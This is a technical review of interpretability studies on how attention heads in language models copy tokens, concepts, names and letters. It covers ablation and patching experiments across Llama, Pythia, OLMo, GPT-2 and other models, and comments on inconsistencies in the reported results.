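To find heads that carry more than a single token, Feucht and colleagues wrote a line of random tokens followed by a name or phrase of several tokens, then repeated the random tokens and the first token of the name or phrase. For "waxwing", whose first two tokens are "w" and "ax", the prompt ends at the second "w". A head that carries only the next token would help the model predict "w" but not "ax". They took each head's output at the position just before the second "w" and patched it into a prompt whose first line contained other tokens. If this made "ax" more likely one step later, the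 head had probably carried more than a single token. A head's score is the average rise in the second token's probability over 1,024 names and phrases. To find token-level heads, they used only random tokens and measured the rise in the next token's probability.

Few heads were near the top of both rankings. Across all heads, the scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3 8B and negatively correlated in Llama-2 7B, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. But the effects of single heads were tiny. The best concept-level head in Llama-2 7B raised the probability of the later token by 0.0011, and the next best head had about a tenth of that effect. Some heads also raised the probability of later tokens in random sequences, where there is no concept to copy, though in every model the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

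Attention patterns give independent support for the distinction between token-level and concept-level heads. Token-level heads tend to attend to the next token, whereas concept-level heads tend to attend to the last token of the next word, where earlier layers have usually gathered the word's meaning. In Llama-2 7B, token-level copying scores had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token, and concept-level copying scores had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the last token of the next word. Not every head fits one type, however, as the head with the third-highest token-level score in this model also attends to the ends of words.

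The strongest evidence comes from removing the heads. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that stopped before the tenth word. Depending on the task, the second list repeated the first, translated it into English, or gave synonyms or antonyms. One version used random tokens instead of words. To remove the top heads in each ranking, the researchers replaced their outputs with average outputs at every position. They tested 1,024 prompts per task.

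| Task | Without token-level heads | Without concept-level heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | little effect |
| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little effect | accuracy drops |

These results are for Llama-2 7B. The design is persuasive because each set of heads is a control for the other. If one set were just more important to the model overall, removing it would do more damage on every task. The model can still copy English words when either set is removed, presumably because the other set can do it too.

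The gap between translation and copying random tokens was widest after removing about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. With only 32 token-level heads removed, the model repeated a sentence with the same meaning but different wording, for example turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". Llama-3 8B, asked to repeat a Python loop, wrote a one-line version that does the same thing.

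The separation is less clear in two other models. In OLMo-2 7B, removing concept-level heads also hurt the copying of random tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, removing token-level heads also hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so the two kinds of copying may not have separated fully in Pythia.

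To check what the concept-level heads carry, they took these heads' outputs from a prompt that translates a word from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2 7B then tended to give the Spanish prompt's word, but in Chinese. Patching another set, which they call function-vector heads, changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The division isn't complete, since in each Llama model the same head came first in both rankings.

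A head that copies the meaning of "water" might promote other spellings and translations along with the word itself, and so miss the narrow MAPS cut-off for copying. M also has no rows for the multi-token names and phrases that Feucht and colleagues used to find these heads. The Llama-3.1 models could therefore have many heads that copy concepts, even though Elhelo and Geva found few copying heads in them.

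The distinction between token-level and concept-level heads is even less clear for single-token words. When Feucht and colleagues repeated the removals with such words, removing concept-level heads damaged translation less, which suggests that token-level heads can help with the meaning of short words. Elhelo and Geva's copying list contains only single-token words, so their test is poorly suited to telling the two kinds of head apart.

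### Two routes to a pronoun

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same division in a task where the routes can give different answers. A typical text says that a technician thought he was having a bad day and that a customer felt energetic because she had slept well. The model must then choose the pronoun in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". It answers "he" if it retrieves the technician's pronoun and "she" if it repeats the most recent one. Adding the sentence about the customer cut Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy from 83% to 51%, and Gemma-2 9B's from 94% to 80%.

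To find the heads for each route, Trinley and colleagues swapped the order of the technician and customer sentences and patched head outputs at the last prompt position between the two versions. They ranked the heads on 50 prompts, then removed the top ones on 50 others by setting their outputs to zero. They also removed the same number of random heads for comparison. Each table cell gives the number of heads removed, the accuracy before and after, and the change after removing random heads.

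| Model | Concept-level heads | Token-level heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11: 1.00 to 0.96 (random −0.04) | 21: 0.48 to 0.76 (random −0.04) |
| OLMo-2 1B | 11: 0.94 to 0.16 (random −0.07) | 72: 0.80 to 0.44 (random −0.22) |
| OLMo-2 7B | 11: 0.80 to 0.16 (random 0.00) | 41: 0.34 to 0.08 (random −0.01) |
| OLMo-2 13B | 16: 0.98 to 0.70 (random 0.00) | 61: 0.68 to 0.64 (random 0.00) |
| Gemma-2 9B | 23: 0.98 to 0.86 (random −0.02) | 49: 0.80 to 0.64 (random −0.03) |
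| Qwen2.5 7B | 29: 0.88 to 0.30 (random −0.07) | 1: 0.46 to 0.90 (random −0.05) |

Trinley and colleagues report token-level changes of +0.40 for Llama-3.1 8B and −0.36 for OLMo-2 7B, but the accuracies they give imply changes of +0.28 and −0.26.

In three of the six models, removing between 11 and 29 concept-level heads destroyed most of the model's ability to choose the pronoun, while removing random heads had little effect. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing concept-level heads did no more damage than removing random ones. On the token-level prompts, removing many more heads had a smaller effect in most models. Removing a single head from Qwen2.5 7B nearly doubled its accuracy, and Llama-3.1 8B also improved. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the two routes compete, so removing the heads that repeat the latest pronoun can improve a model's answers.

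The first set of heads clearly matters, but it is less clear that the two sets do what their names suggest. The technician is "he" in both versions, so a head that perfectly retrieved the technician's pronoun would write the same thing in each, and patching it should change nothing. The published example for the token-level ranking is even harder to follow. The most recent pronoun is "he" in the prompt that supplies the head's output, but the score rewards a rise in "she", so a head that repeats the most recent pronoun would get a negative score.

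The prompt for scoring answers also lists "he", "she" and "they" as options, so a head could copy the answer from that list instead of from the story. The number of heads removed ranges from 1 to 72, and if Trinley and colleagues chose each number for its effect on the same 50 prompts, the changes in the table are too large. Testing the selected heads on repeated lists of random tokens, as Feucht and colleagues did, would show more directly whether the heads copy tokens or concepts.

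### Exact names depend on the rest of the sentence

Both of these studies changed what heads contribute. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) left the heads in place and cut connections between positions in Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 36 layers. They put 100 famous names, half of them one token long and half two tokens long, into five prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. They counted an answer as exact if it reproduced the name as written, and as inexact if it referred to the same person in another way, such as "Albert".

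To find out which layers do the copying, they let the model read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of its layers, but often did when it was in the second half. Two groups of layers were important, one around layer 20 and another near the end. Blocking access to the name in either group also caused the most failures, while blocking it around layer 24, between the two groups, did little harm in most prompts.

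These window results cover four of the five prompts and count inexact answers as successes. He and colleagues also left out names that the model got wrong when the surrounding words couldn't attend to the name. The claim that late layers are enough therefore applies to recovering who the person is, for the names that were kept.

Copying the exact name often also depended on the other words in the prompt attending to it. He and colleagues stopped those words from attending to the name, but still let the last position, where the model produces its answer, attend to everything. Almost half of the answers became inexact. For example, the model answered "George" instead of "Orwell", although the last position could still attend to "Orwell" directly.

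In two of the prompts, many answers were wrong. Asked which of apple, mouse, Nobel and flute is a person's name, the model answered "Mouse". In these prompts, the last position had itself stopped attending strongly to the name in the late layers. When He and colleagues restored this attention to its normal level, almost all the answers again referred to the right person. So the other words had been helping the model find the name. Letting those words attend to the name in only two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, restored many exact answers.

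A further test counts against the obvious explanation, that the other words store a second copy of the name. When the last position could not attend to the name itself, nearly all answers were wrong, even though the other words had attended to it normally. Adding a fitting description after the name, such as "a physicist" for Einstein, recovered some of the names, but a wrong profession or "a human" made little difference.

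This agrees with Feucht and colleagues' claim that a model can recover what a name refers to without reproducing its tokens. The evidence comes from one model, tested on people it already had information about. With an invented name, the model would have no "George" to recover, and the same intervention might produce only errors. The experiments by He and colleagues also used whole layers, so they don't identify which heads do the copying.

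### Why copying can still fail

A model with working induction heads can still copy badly. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in June 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. The models had to reproduce strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols that used only two different symbols, or turn a list of 200 to 500 numbers into a Python list. All five made errors on inputs that fitted easily into their context windows, and accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

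One wrong symbol made the whole answer wrong, so a model that copies each symbol correctly 99.9% of the time would reproduce only about 37% of 1,000-symbol strings. Wen and colleagues also set Gemini's reasoning to low and turned it off for DeepSeek and Qwen, so the results mainly concern copying with little intermediate reasoning.

Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string had 1,000 symbols, then flipped some at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen copied these strings less accurately when more of the blocks remained intact. A regular string would be easier for a person to copy, but an induction head can continue from the wrong place in one. For example, if a model copying 011010 has written "01" so far, the original contains two matches, one followed by 1 and the other by 0. Matching only the last two symbols doesn't determine which one the head should continue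 from.

Wen and colleagues conjecture that frontier models combine this kind of matching with a rough sense of position. They did not examine the heads of those models, and their internal evidence comes from a small two-layer model they trained to copy strings of up to 100 symbols. When that model copied one string incorrectly, the head in its last layer attended to the correct symbol but also to wrong ones nearby, spaced at regular intervals.

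They then changed how models represent position, giving each token a row and a column so that a symbol and its copy share a column. One-layer models with this change, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, made no errors on strings up to about 1,000 times as long. The change affects where heads attend but not the OV calculation, so the difficulty for these small models was finding the right symbol rather than writing it. No score based on M would have detected that difficulty.

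### Which kind of copying a prompt tests

Because a model can copy in several ways, the effect of removing heads depends on how many of those ways the prompt leaves open.

| Prompt | What can produce the right answer | Meaning of a failure after removing heads |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated list of random tokens | token-level induction | the model needed the heads to copy exact tokens |
| A repeated list of ordinary words | token-level or concept-level heads | the removal damaged both routes, or a step they share |
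| A list and its translation | concept-level heads, plus heads that set the output language | the model lost the meaning or the task |
| Solved examples with arrows, then a new word | any copying head that reads the word before the arrow | the model lost the pattern, the place to read from or the ability to write the word |
| A question about a name in the text | exact copying, or knowledge of the person | unclear unless exact and inexact answers are counted separately |

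Elhelo and Geva's copying test has the fourth format. When they removed 150 heads from Llama-3.1 8B, the model almost stopped repeating words. When Feucht and colleagues removed either of their two sets of heads from Llama-2 7B, the copying of English words stayed intact. These results don't conflict, because the 150 heads may include some from both routes, and the arrow prompt also requires the model to infer a rule.

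Testing the model on two more prompts with the same arrows, and with the same heads removed, would help separate these explanations. One prompt would use random tokens in place of words, and the other would ask for a translation. The removed heads copy tokens if the model fails only on the random tokens, and carry meanings if it fails only on the translation. If it fails on both, it has probably lost the pattern or can no longer find the word before the arrow, and the result is weak evidence of what the heads write.

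## Heads that copy names

Much of what researchers know about copying names comes from sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They call the task indirect-object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The correct answer is the name that appears only once. Researchers usually measure performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. The model's accuracy at choosing between the two names is the share of prompts where this difference is positive, and random guessing would get 50%. A model can do well on both measures and still rank an ordinary word such as "the" above both names.

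### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's answer. They took each head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names and patched it into the run on the normal sentence, but only along the direct path from that head to the logits. The other heads kept their normal outputs, so any change in the logit difference came from the patched head's own output.

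Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, lowered the logit difference considerably. Patching two heads in layers 10 and 11 raised it. These two, called negative name movers, attend to a name but lower its score.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether these heads copy names in general. They took the vector at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was for more than 95% of names with each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% with an average head. With the negative name movers, it was for 98% of names when the sign of the result was reversed.

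When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only about 5%. They repeated the search with the name movers switched off and found eight backup name movers, heads that now affected the answer. The eight do not all behave the same way, and one lowers the logits of names instead of raising them.

### Why a head would lower the right answer

On this task, the negative name movers work against the correct answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Copy Suppression* by studying one of the two heads, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary text. When earlier components favour a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its score. They call this behaviour copy suppression and attributed about 77% of the head's effect to it.

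In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers in layer 9 have already made "Mary" a more likely prediction by layer 10. Because of this, the negative head attends to "Mary" and makes it less likely. This leaves the model somewhat less confident here, but on ordinary text it stops the model from repeating earlier words too readily.

Copy suppression also explains some self-repair, because the negative head subtracts less from the score for "Mary" once a name mover is removed. Ahmad and colleagues describe this kind of weakening opposition.

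### What MAPS adds to the known heads

Elhelo and Geva compared their scores for GPT-2 small with these known heads. MAPS classifies all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. This is a weak test of the method, because the relation score is nearly the same calculation as Wang and colleagues' copy test, a similarity Elhelo and Geva acknowledge. The main difference is that MAPS counts only the top token, while the older test counted the top five.

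Elhelo and Geva applied the score to all 144 heads in the model. They report in their appendix that this identified 21 more name-copying heads, for a total of 24, or one head in six. Six of the 21 are known backup heads. MAPS missed the other two known backups, one that promotes names and one that suppresses them.

The main text gives a different number, 25 heads "that implement similar operations but were not recognized in prior analyses". The appendix supports only 15 such heads that copy names, since Wang and colleagues had already recognised six of the 21. For the name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues had not classified, Elhelo and Geva report a correlation of 0.94 between relation scores and output scores, with a p-value of 2.5 in ten million. These figures also imply 15 heads, the only sample size that fits both under the standard test for a correlation.

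The most likely explanation for the 25 is that it also includes heads that suppress names. There would be four of these if the 25 includes the six backups and ten if it doesn't, but Elhelo and Geva give no breakdown. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the 31 name-copying heads and 15 heads that map countries to capitals do add up to their total of 46.

The weights of the 15 heads suggest that they copy names, and the correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that they can. But Elhelo and Geva measured that correlation while forcing each head to attend to the name. The heads may well be inactive in the sentence about Mary and John, as head 8.11 was on one of two prompts.

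A third possibility is that a head copies both names. Wang and colleagues searched for heads that change the difference between the two names' scores. A head that attends equally to "Mary" and "John" and copies both would raise both scores by similar amounts, so their search would miss it even if it were active on every prompt. Researchers could tell such a head from an idle one by measuring how much attention each of the 15 heads gives to the names and how much it raises both names' scores relative to those of other words.

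The comparison is less clear for GPT-2 medium. Elhelo and Geva first excluded five heads that Merullo and colleagues had labelled "mover heads" in a figure but not explained in the text. MAPS classifies all the remaining mover heads as name-copying heads. However, some of the mover heads were also found in a task about coloured objects, where they copy colours, so "name-copying head" is too narrow a description for at least some of them.

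### Models that prefer the wrong name

Wang and colleagues studied a fully trained model. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the task through training and found a period when models choose the wrong name more often than not. They used the Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers saved them at 154 points during training. They also trained their own 160M model and saved it more often.

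In all three official models, accuracy starts near 50%, falls well below it within the first 2,000 training steps and later rises to nearly 100%. At its lowest point, the 160M model prefers the correct name on 31.7% of prompts, the 410M model on 29.3% and the 1B model on 36.3%. Meanwhile, the 160M model keeps getting better at predicting ordinary text.

The dip appears across training runs and templates. Nine other 160M models, with different random seeds, data order or initial weights, all fell below 50%, averaging 27.7%. The official 160M model ranked the correct name higher in only one of 34 sentences that Dahiya and Blondin wrote by hand.

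At this stage, however, the model rarely predicts either name. It gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts its top token is neither name. The model therefore prefers the wrong name only relative to the correct one.

To find where the wrong preference comes from, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the vector at the second "John" with random numbers of the same overall size. This raised the logit difference by 0.92 in the early 160M model and lowered it by 4.13 in the fully trained one. The information stored at the second mention therefore hurts the answer early in training and helps it later. Because the replacement erases everything at that position, it doesn't identify which information is harmful or which heads use it.

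### From harmful heads to copying heads

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the heads responsible, and took care not to test heads on the prompts that had picked them out.

1. They replaced each head's output on one set of prompts, and kept the head if this raised both the probability of the correct name and its lead over the stronger of two rivals, the repeated name and a name that wasn't in the prompt.
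2. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and then fixed the list.
3. They averaged each head's output at the last position over prompts in which no name repeats.
4. On prompts with other names and other templates, they replaced the outputs of all the listed heads with these averages.

Ordinary patching uses an output from a single prompt, and that output may encode the prompt's name. The patch could then improve the answer by introducing a competitor to "John". Step 3 avoids this by averaging over many names, in both orders, so that the patch doesn't favour any one of them.

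The table shows the results at each model's lowest point. The last two columns come from a separate experiment, described below, in which Dahiya and Blondin changed the name that the heads read.

| Model | Heads on the list | Logit difference after averaging | Score of repeated name after swap | Score of new name after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, their own | 12 of 144 | +0.18 | −0.48 | +0.55 |
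| 160M, official | 21 of 144 | +0.80 | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.29 | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.38 | −0.36 | +0.42 |

The averages improved the choice between the two names in all four models. The lead over both rivals also rose on average, but the results for the 1B model and their own 160M model are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

Dahiya and Blondin compared the listed heads with 200 sets of other heads from the same layers, matched for attention to the names, output size and similar features. In the official 160M model, the listed heads raised the logit difference on these prompts by 1.09, and no matched set raised it by more than 0.06. In their own 160M model, the listed heads raised it by 0.319, only slightly more than the best matched set (0.316). The matching may also be loose, because the heads that write the repeated name most strongly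 are probably already on the list and so can't be used as controls.

The results so far show that the heads do harm, but a head could raise "John" without copying it, for example by raising any common male name. The swap experiment tests whether the heads copy. A head builds its output from value vectors, which carry what it takes from each position it attends to. At the first "John", Dahiya and Blondin replaced the listed heads' value vectors with those from a prompt that had the other name there. They left the text unchanged, including the second "John".

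In every model, the swap lowered the score of "John" and raised the score of the new name by a similar amount. The heads were therefore passing on the identity of the name at the position they read. If they had raised "John" for some other reason, the swap would not have made them favour the new name.

### Why the swap is stronger evidence than a copying score

A copying score shows only that a head's weights encode copying. The swap also tests whether the heads copy a name in a real sentence and whether that copying affects the model's answer. The two names' scores can change only if the heads read from that position during normal processing, carry the name's identity and still influence the result after later layers add their output.

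The copying score is more informative in one respect, because it applies to a single head. Dahiya and Blondin changed between 12 and 22 heads together, and note that individual heads on the list may have different roles. A few heads that copy strongly could produce the whole effect. Swapping the value vectors one head at a time would identify them.

In an appendix, Dahiya and Blondin combine the two kinds of evidence. For each official model, they picked the five heads that pushed the output most strongly towards the repeated name, then checked whether each head attended to that name and whether its weights would copy it. Four of the five heads passed in the 160M model, and all five passed in each larger model. All five heads from the 160M model, including the one that failed, are also on the list of harmful heads.

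Dahiya and Blondin treat these checks only as support. They sensibly warn that a head's output can look like copying when a researcher translates it into tokens, even though the direction behind that reading doesn't cause the model's behaviour. In the experiment they cite for this, they found a direction in the residual stream at the second "John" that separates repeated names from new ones. Removing this direction should have helped if it caused the wrong preference, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to as low as 23.0%. The result shows that readable information need not be the harmful information, but it doesn't show a head with a high copying score failing to copy. Nobody appears to have tested the relation scores from MAPS in this way either.

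### Suppression comes later

The models recover partly because a head learns to lower the repeated name's logit. In each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and picked the head whose replacement hurt the model's choice of name most. Replacing this head's output reduced the logit difference by 2.66 in the 160M model, 1.76 in the 410M model and 1.59 in the 1B model. Accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99%, so other components also help the model choose.

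They then traced the same head back through training. In the 160M model, it is head 9 in layer 8.

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the score of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.02 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.59 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.22 |

The head does almost nothing when the model's choices are at their worst, and within 1,000 steps it gives most of its attention to the repeated name. To test whether this change could cause the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. The same procedure closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

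Two controls make this more convincing. Transplanting eight random heads closed at most 11% of the gap. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left the 160M model at 36% accuracy, so the early head isn't just a weak version of the later one. In the 410M model, adding the final weights of eight heads that raise the correct name brought the total to 88%, which suggests that the trained model needs both copying and suppression.

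This suppressing head attends to "John" and lowers the wrong answer, while the negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" and lower the correct one. MAPS could give both the same label, because the difference is in which name they attend to. In the official 160M model, the copying heads that hurt the answer early in training later improve it.

Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops before suppression, but it may be because copying is a common rule in text and the exception is rare. They trained ten tiny models on sequences of three symbols in which the answer was usually the last symbol. In 2–10% of the examples, the last symbol repeated the first, and the answer was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on these exceptions during training. Such a mixture is therefore enough to produce a dip, but the experiment doesn't establish that it caused the dip in Pythia.

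The same order appears in two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained independently. A different head in each model came to suppress the repeated name. At step 1,500, replacing that head changed the logit difference by only about 0.002. By the end of training, replacing it lowered the difference by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other.

### The same kinds of head in other models

Even if individual heads differ between two copies of GPT-2, different models might still have the same kinds of head. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each have about a billion active parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

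Xu chose heads by where they attend, then replaced their outputs with averages. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the correct name was the model's top token. In the last two rows, brackets show the average change over ten draws when the same number of random heads from the same layers were replaced instead.

| Heads replaced | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
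| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Attend to the preceding token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the correct name | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

The heads that matter most in Pythia attend to the preceding token, while those in OLMo attend to the repeated name and those in OLMoE attend to the correct name. Xu initially called OLMo's contrast with random heads infinite because ablating one random set had improved accuracy. Over ten random sets, ablation lowered accuracy on average, so the contrast is less extreme. Ablating the heads that attend to the correct name in OLMo lowers accuracy by an amount within one standard deviation of the random average.

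Xu concludes that the heads attending to the correct name in Pythia 1B correlate with the right answer but don't cause it, because replacing them raised accuracy. However, replacing both these heads and the ones that attend to the repeated name cut accuracy by 53 points, while replacing only the latter cut it by 33. The logit difference also fell from +4.00 to −0.47. The heads that attend to the correct name therefore seem to contribute when the other group is missing, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

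In OLMoE, replacing the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so those heads contribute too.

Xu calls heads "name movers" because they attend to the correct name, without first checking whether their OV matrices copy it. The study is therefore good evidence that models rely on different attention patterns, but weaker evidence about which heads copy names. Scoring the same heads with MAPS would test whether their OV matrices copy names.

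Choosing heads by attention can also miss important ones. In Pythia 1B, the suppressing head that Dahiya and Blondin identified is head 0 in layer 11, which gives the second mention 53% of its attention on their prompts. Xu replaced five heads chosen for attending to the repeated name, and this head wasn't among them, although none of the five gave that name more than 50% of its attention. The omission could be due to the different prompts in the two studies, or to Xu's requirement that a head give the repeated name at least twice as much attention as the correct one.

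### Can GPT-2 small do the task?

Xu reports that GPT-2 small can barely complete the prompts with the correct name. That name was the model's top token on 13% of prompts and ranked above the repeated name on only 57%. Wang and colleagues, whose account depends on the model doing the task well, found that it preferred the correct name on more than 99% of prompts, with an average logit difference of about 3.6.

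Xu attributes the failure to the model's size, but other results contradict this. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* found that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of prompts right. Dahiya and Blondin measured final logit differences of 3.4 and 3.6 for the two Stanford models, which have the same size and design as GPT-2 small. Pythia 160M, which is slightly larger, reaches 3.8.

The cause is therefore probably how Xu ran the test, though the published description doesn't show what went wrong. Xu's template is almost the same as Wang and colleagues', except that it is printed with a space after "to". If that space was in the input, the usual token for a name, which starts with a space, would no longer fit. But the same problem would have affected the three larger models, which nearly always ranked the correct name higher.

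Another possible cause is that GPT-2's tokenizer splits some of the names. Xu checked that each name was a single token only for the three larger models. This is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because GPT-2's tokenizer keeps more of the names in the MAPS lists whole than Pythia's does.

An incompletely trained GPT-2 would fit the figures best. At step 1,500, the two Stanford models had logit differences of −1.5 and −1.7, so they must have passed through a stage near 57% later in training. This is only a guess about which weights Xu used, and running the 500 prompts on the released GPT-2 small would test it. Until someone does that, the 57% is a poor reason to doubt the original circuit.

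### Circuits that change with the prompt

Even within one model, the circuit may differ between sentences. Earlier methods usually average over many prompts, which can blend several mechanisms into one. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced the task one prompt at a time in GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Gemma-2 2B in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*.

Their method starts from a head that affects the answer and looks for the cause of its attention to a particular word. It splits the vectors that the head compares into the contributions of earlier components, then splits each contribution along the directions to which the head's QK matrix responds. It removes the most influential pieces until the head's attention to the word falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention, and the method repeats these steps for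 the heads that sent them.

The resulting circuits fall into distinct groups. In GPT-2 small, they depend strongly on the order of the names, so "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" lead to different circuits. In Pythia 160M, they depend more on small changes in wording. The same heads often appear in several groups but receive different signals, so they find the correct name in different ways. When Franco and colleagues gave the models the task in several languages, the models again reused components, but many of the signals were specific to one language.

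The method establishes what causes a head's attention, which isn't always what causes the model's answer. Franco and colleagues also removed some of the signals to see whether the model did worse at the task, and this often had a measurable effect. They had a language model describe each signal, then tested the descriptions against new examples. The descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, so many parts of these circuits still have no reliable description.

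These differences are in how a head finds the name. A relation score cannot measure them, because it is the same for "Mary and John" as for "John and Mary".

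## Heads that extract letters

Extracting letters is a harder test than copying because the model must have learned from text how its tokens are spelled. If no head outputs a word's last letter, the model may never have learned that letter, or may produce it in some other way.

### How a model learns to spell

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained models about the size of GPT-2 small on altered versions of ordinary web text. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Half of the tokens did, so guessing would score 50%. They matched the lengths of the two halves, because a probe could otherwise do well by recognising long tokens. The probe scored 66.7% on their own model, 75.5% on GPT-2 and 84.0% on GPT-J.

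| Training text | Tokenizer splits words | One token per word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each token replaced by its own fixed random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random each time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

Fixed random strings preserve the grammar and meaning of the text but break the link between a word's spelling and meaning. The fall in the second row suggests that models learn much of their spelling from this link. For example, English words ending in "-ed" often describe the past, so a model that treats "walked" as a past tense has learned something about its last letters. When Sato and Sasano removed endings that mark plurals, tenses and comparatives from the training text, the probe's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 58.2%.

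The probe still scored 58.2% on random letters, which contain no language to learn from, when the tokenizer split words. The remaining information comes from the tokenizer, which joins pairs of letters in a fixed order of priority. If it joins "d" and "i" early, a token ending in "d" will seldom come right before one starting with "i" in the same word. A model that learns which tokens follow each other therefore indirectly learns about their letters.

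Learning to spell this way may be inefficient. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes models that receive each token's spelling directly, through vectors for its first 16 bytes that are added to its embedding. At sizes from 40 million to 800 million parameters, these models did better than ordinary ones on both spelling tasks and standard benchmarks.

### Spelling a word out

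Hiraoka and Inui studied spelling in the larger models Llama-3 8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber (6.7 billion parameters). They showed each model three examples such as "hello : h e l l o", followed by a new token. Llama-3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens without a mistake and Amber 58.9%, but these figures aren't directly comparable because each model had its own list of tokens. All four models got more than 94% of first letters right. Accuracy fell for later letters but was still above 70% for the fifth.

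Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to predict each of the first five letters from the embedding alone. In the three models with large vocabularies, the probe for the first letter was right on more than 80% of new tokens, and the probes for later letters did progressively worse. The models' own accuracy fell much less from letter to letter. In Amber, the probe did badly even on the first letter, which the model nearly always got right. An embedding always identifies its token, so later layers can supply letters that a probe can't read from the embedding.

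To find out which layers do this, Hiraoka and Inui probed the models while they were spelling. After "token : t o", the next letter is "k", so they used the probe to predict "k" from the vector at "o". The probe's accuracy jumped at a point they call the breakthrough, which comes a little before the middle of Llama-3 8B and later in Gemma-7B. In three of the four models, the breakthrough came in the layer with the most attention to the target word. The attention figures are averages over each layer's heads, so they don't identify the heads that fetch the letters.

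Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the middle and upper layers reconstruct the spelling. But the vector at "o" can't contain much about the rest of "token" until a head brings that information over. Earlier layers may already have computed the letters at "token" itself, in which case the breakthrough is only the point where attention moves them to "o". Probing the vector at "token" after every layer would distinguish these possibilities.

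Evidence suggests that first-letter information is available in early layers and moves to the end of the prompt in later ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the 26-layer model Gemma-2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". Changing the first-letter information at "dog" in early layers affected the answer, but changing it after layer 17 had little effect, by which point attention had moved the information.

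Later letters seem to depend more on the MLPs. For each letter position, Hiraoka and Inui switched off the 100 MLP neurons in Llama-3 8B that most influenced the model's answer. Accuracy fell only slightly for the first and second letters, but considerably more for the third and later letters.

### Acronyms in GPT-2 small

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) identified individual heads that handle letters. They gave GPT-2 small 800 prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (", which should continue with "CKL". They used unlikely combinations of words so that the model couldn't have memorised the acronyms.

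To find where the third letter comes from, they replaced "Lender" with another word, such as "Tandem", and patched the resulting vectors into the normal run. In early layers, the patch mattered at the "L" of "Lender". From layer 8 onwards, its effect began to shift to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces the letter. Heads must have moved the information, because MLPs process each position separately.

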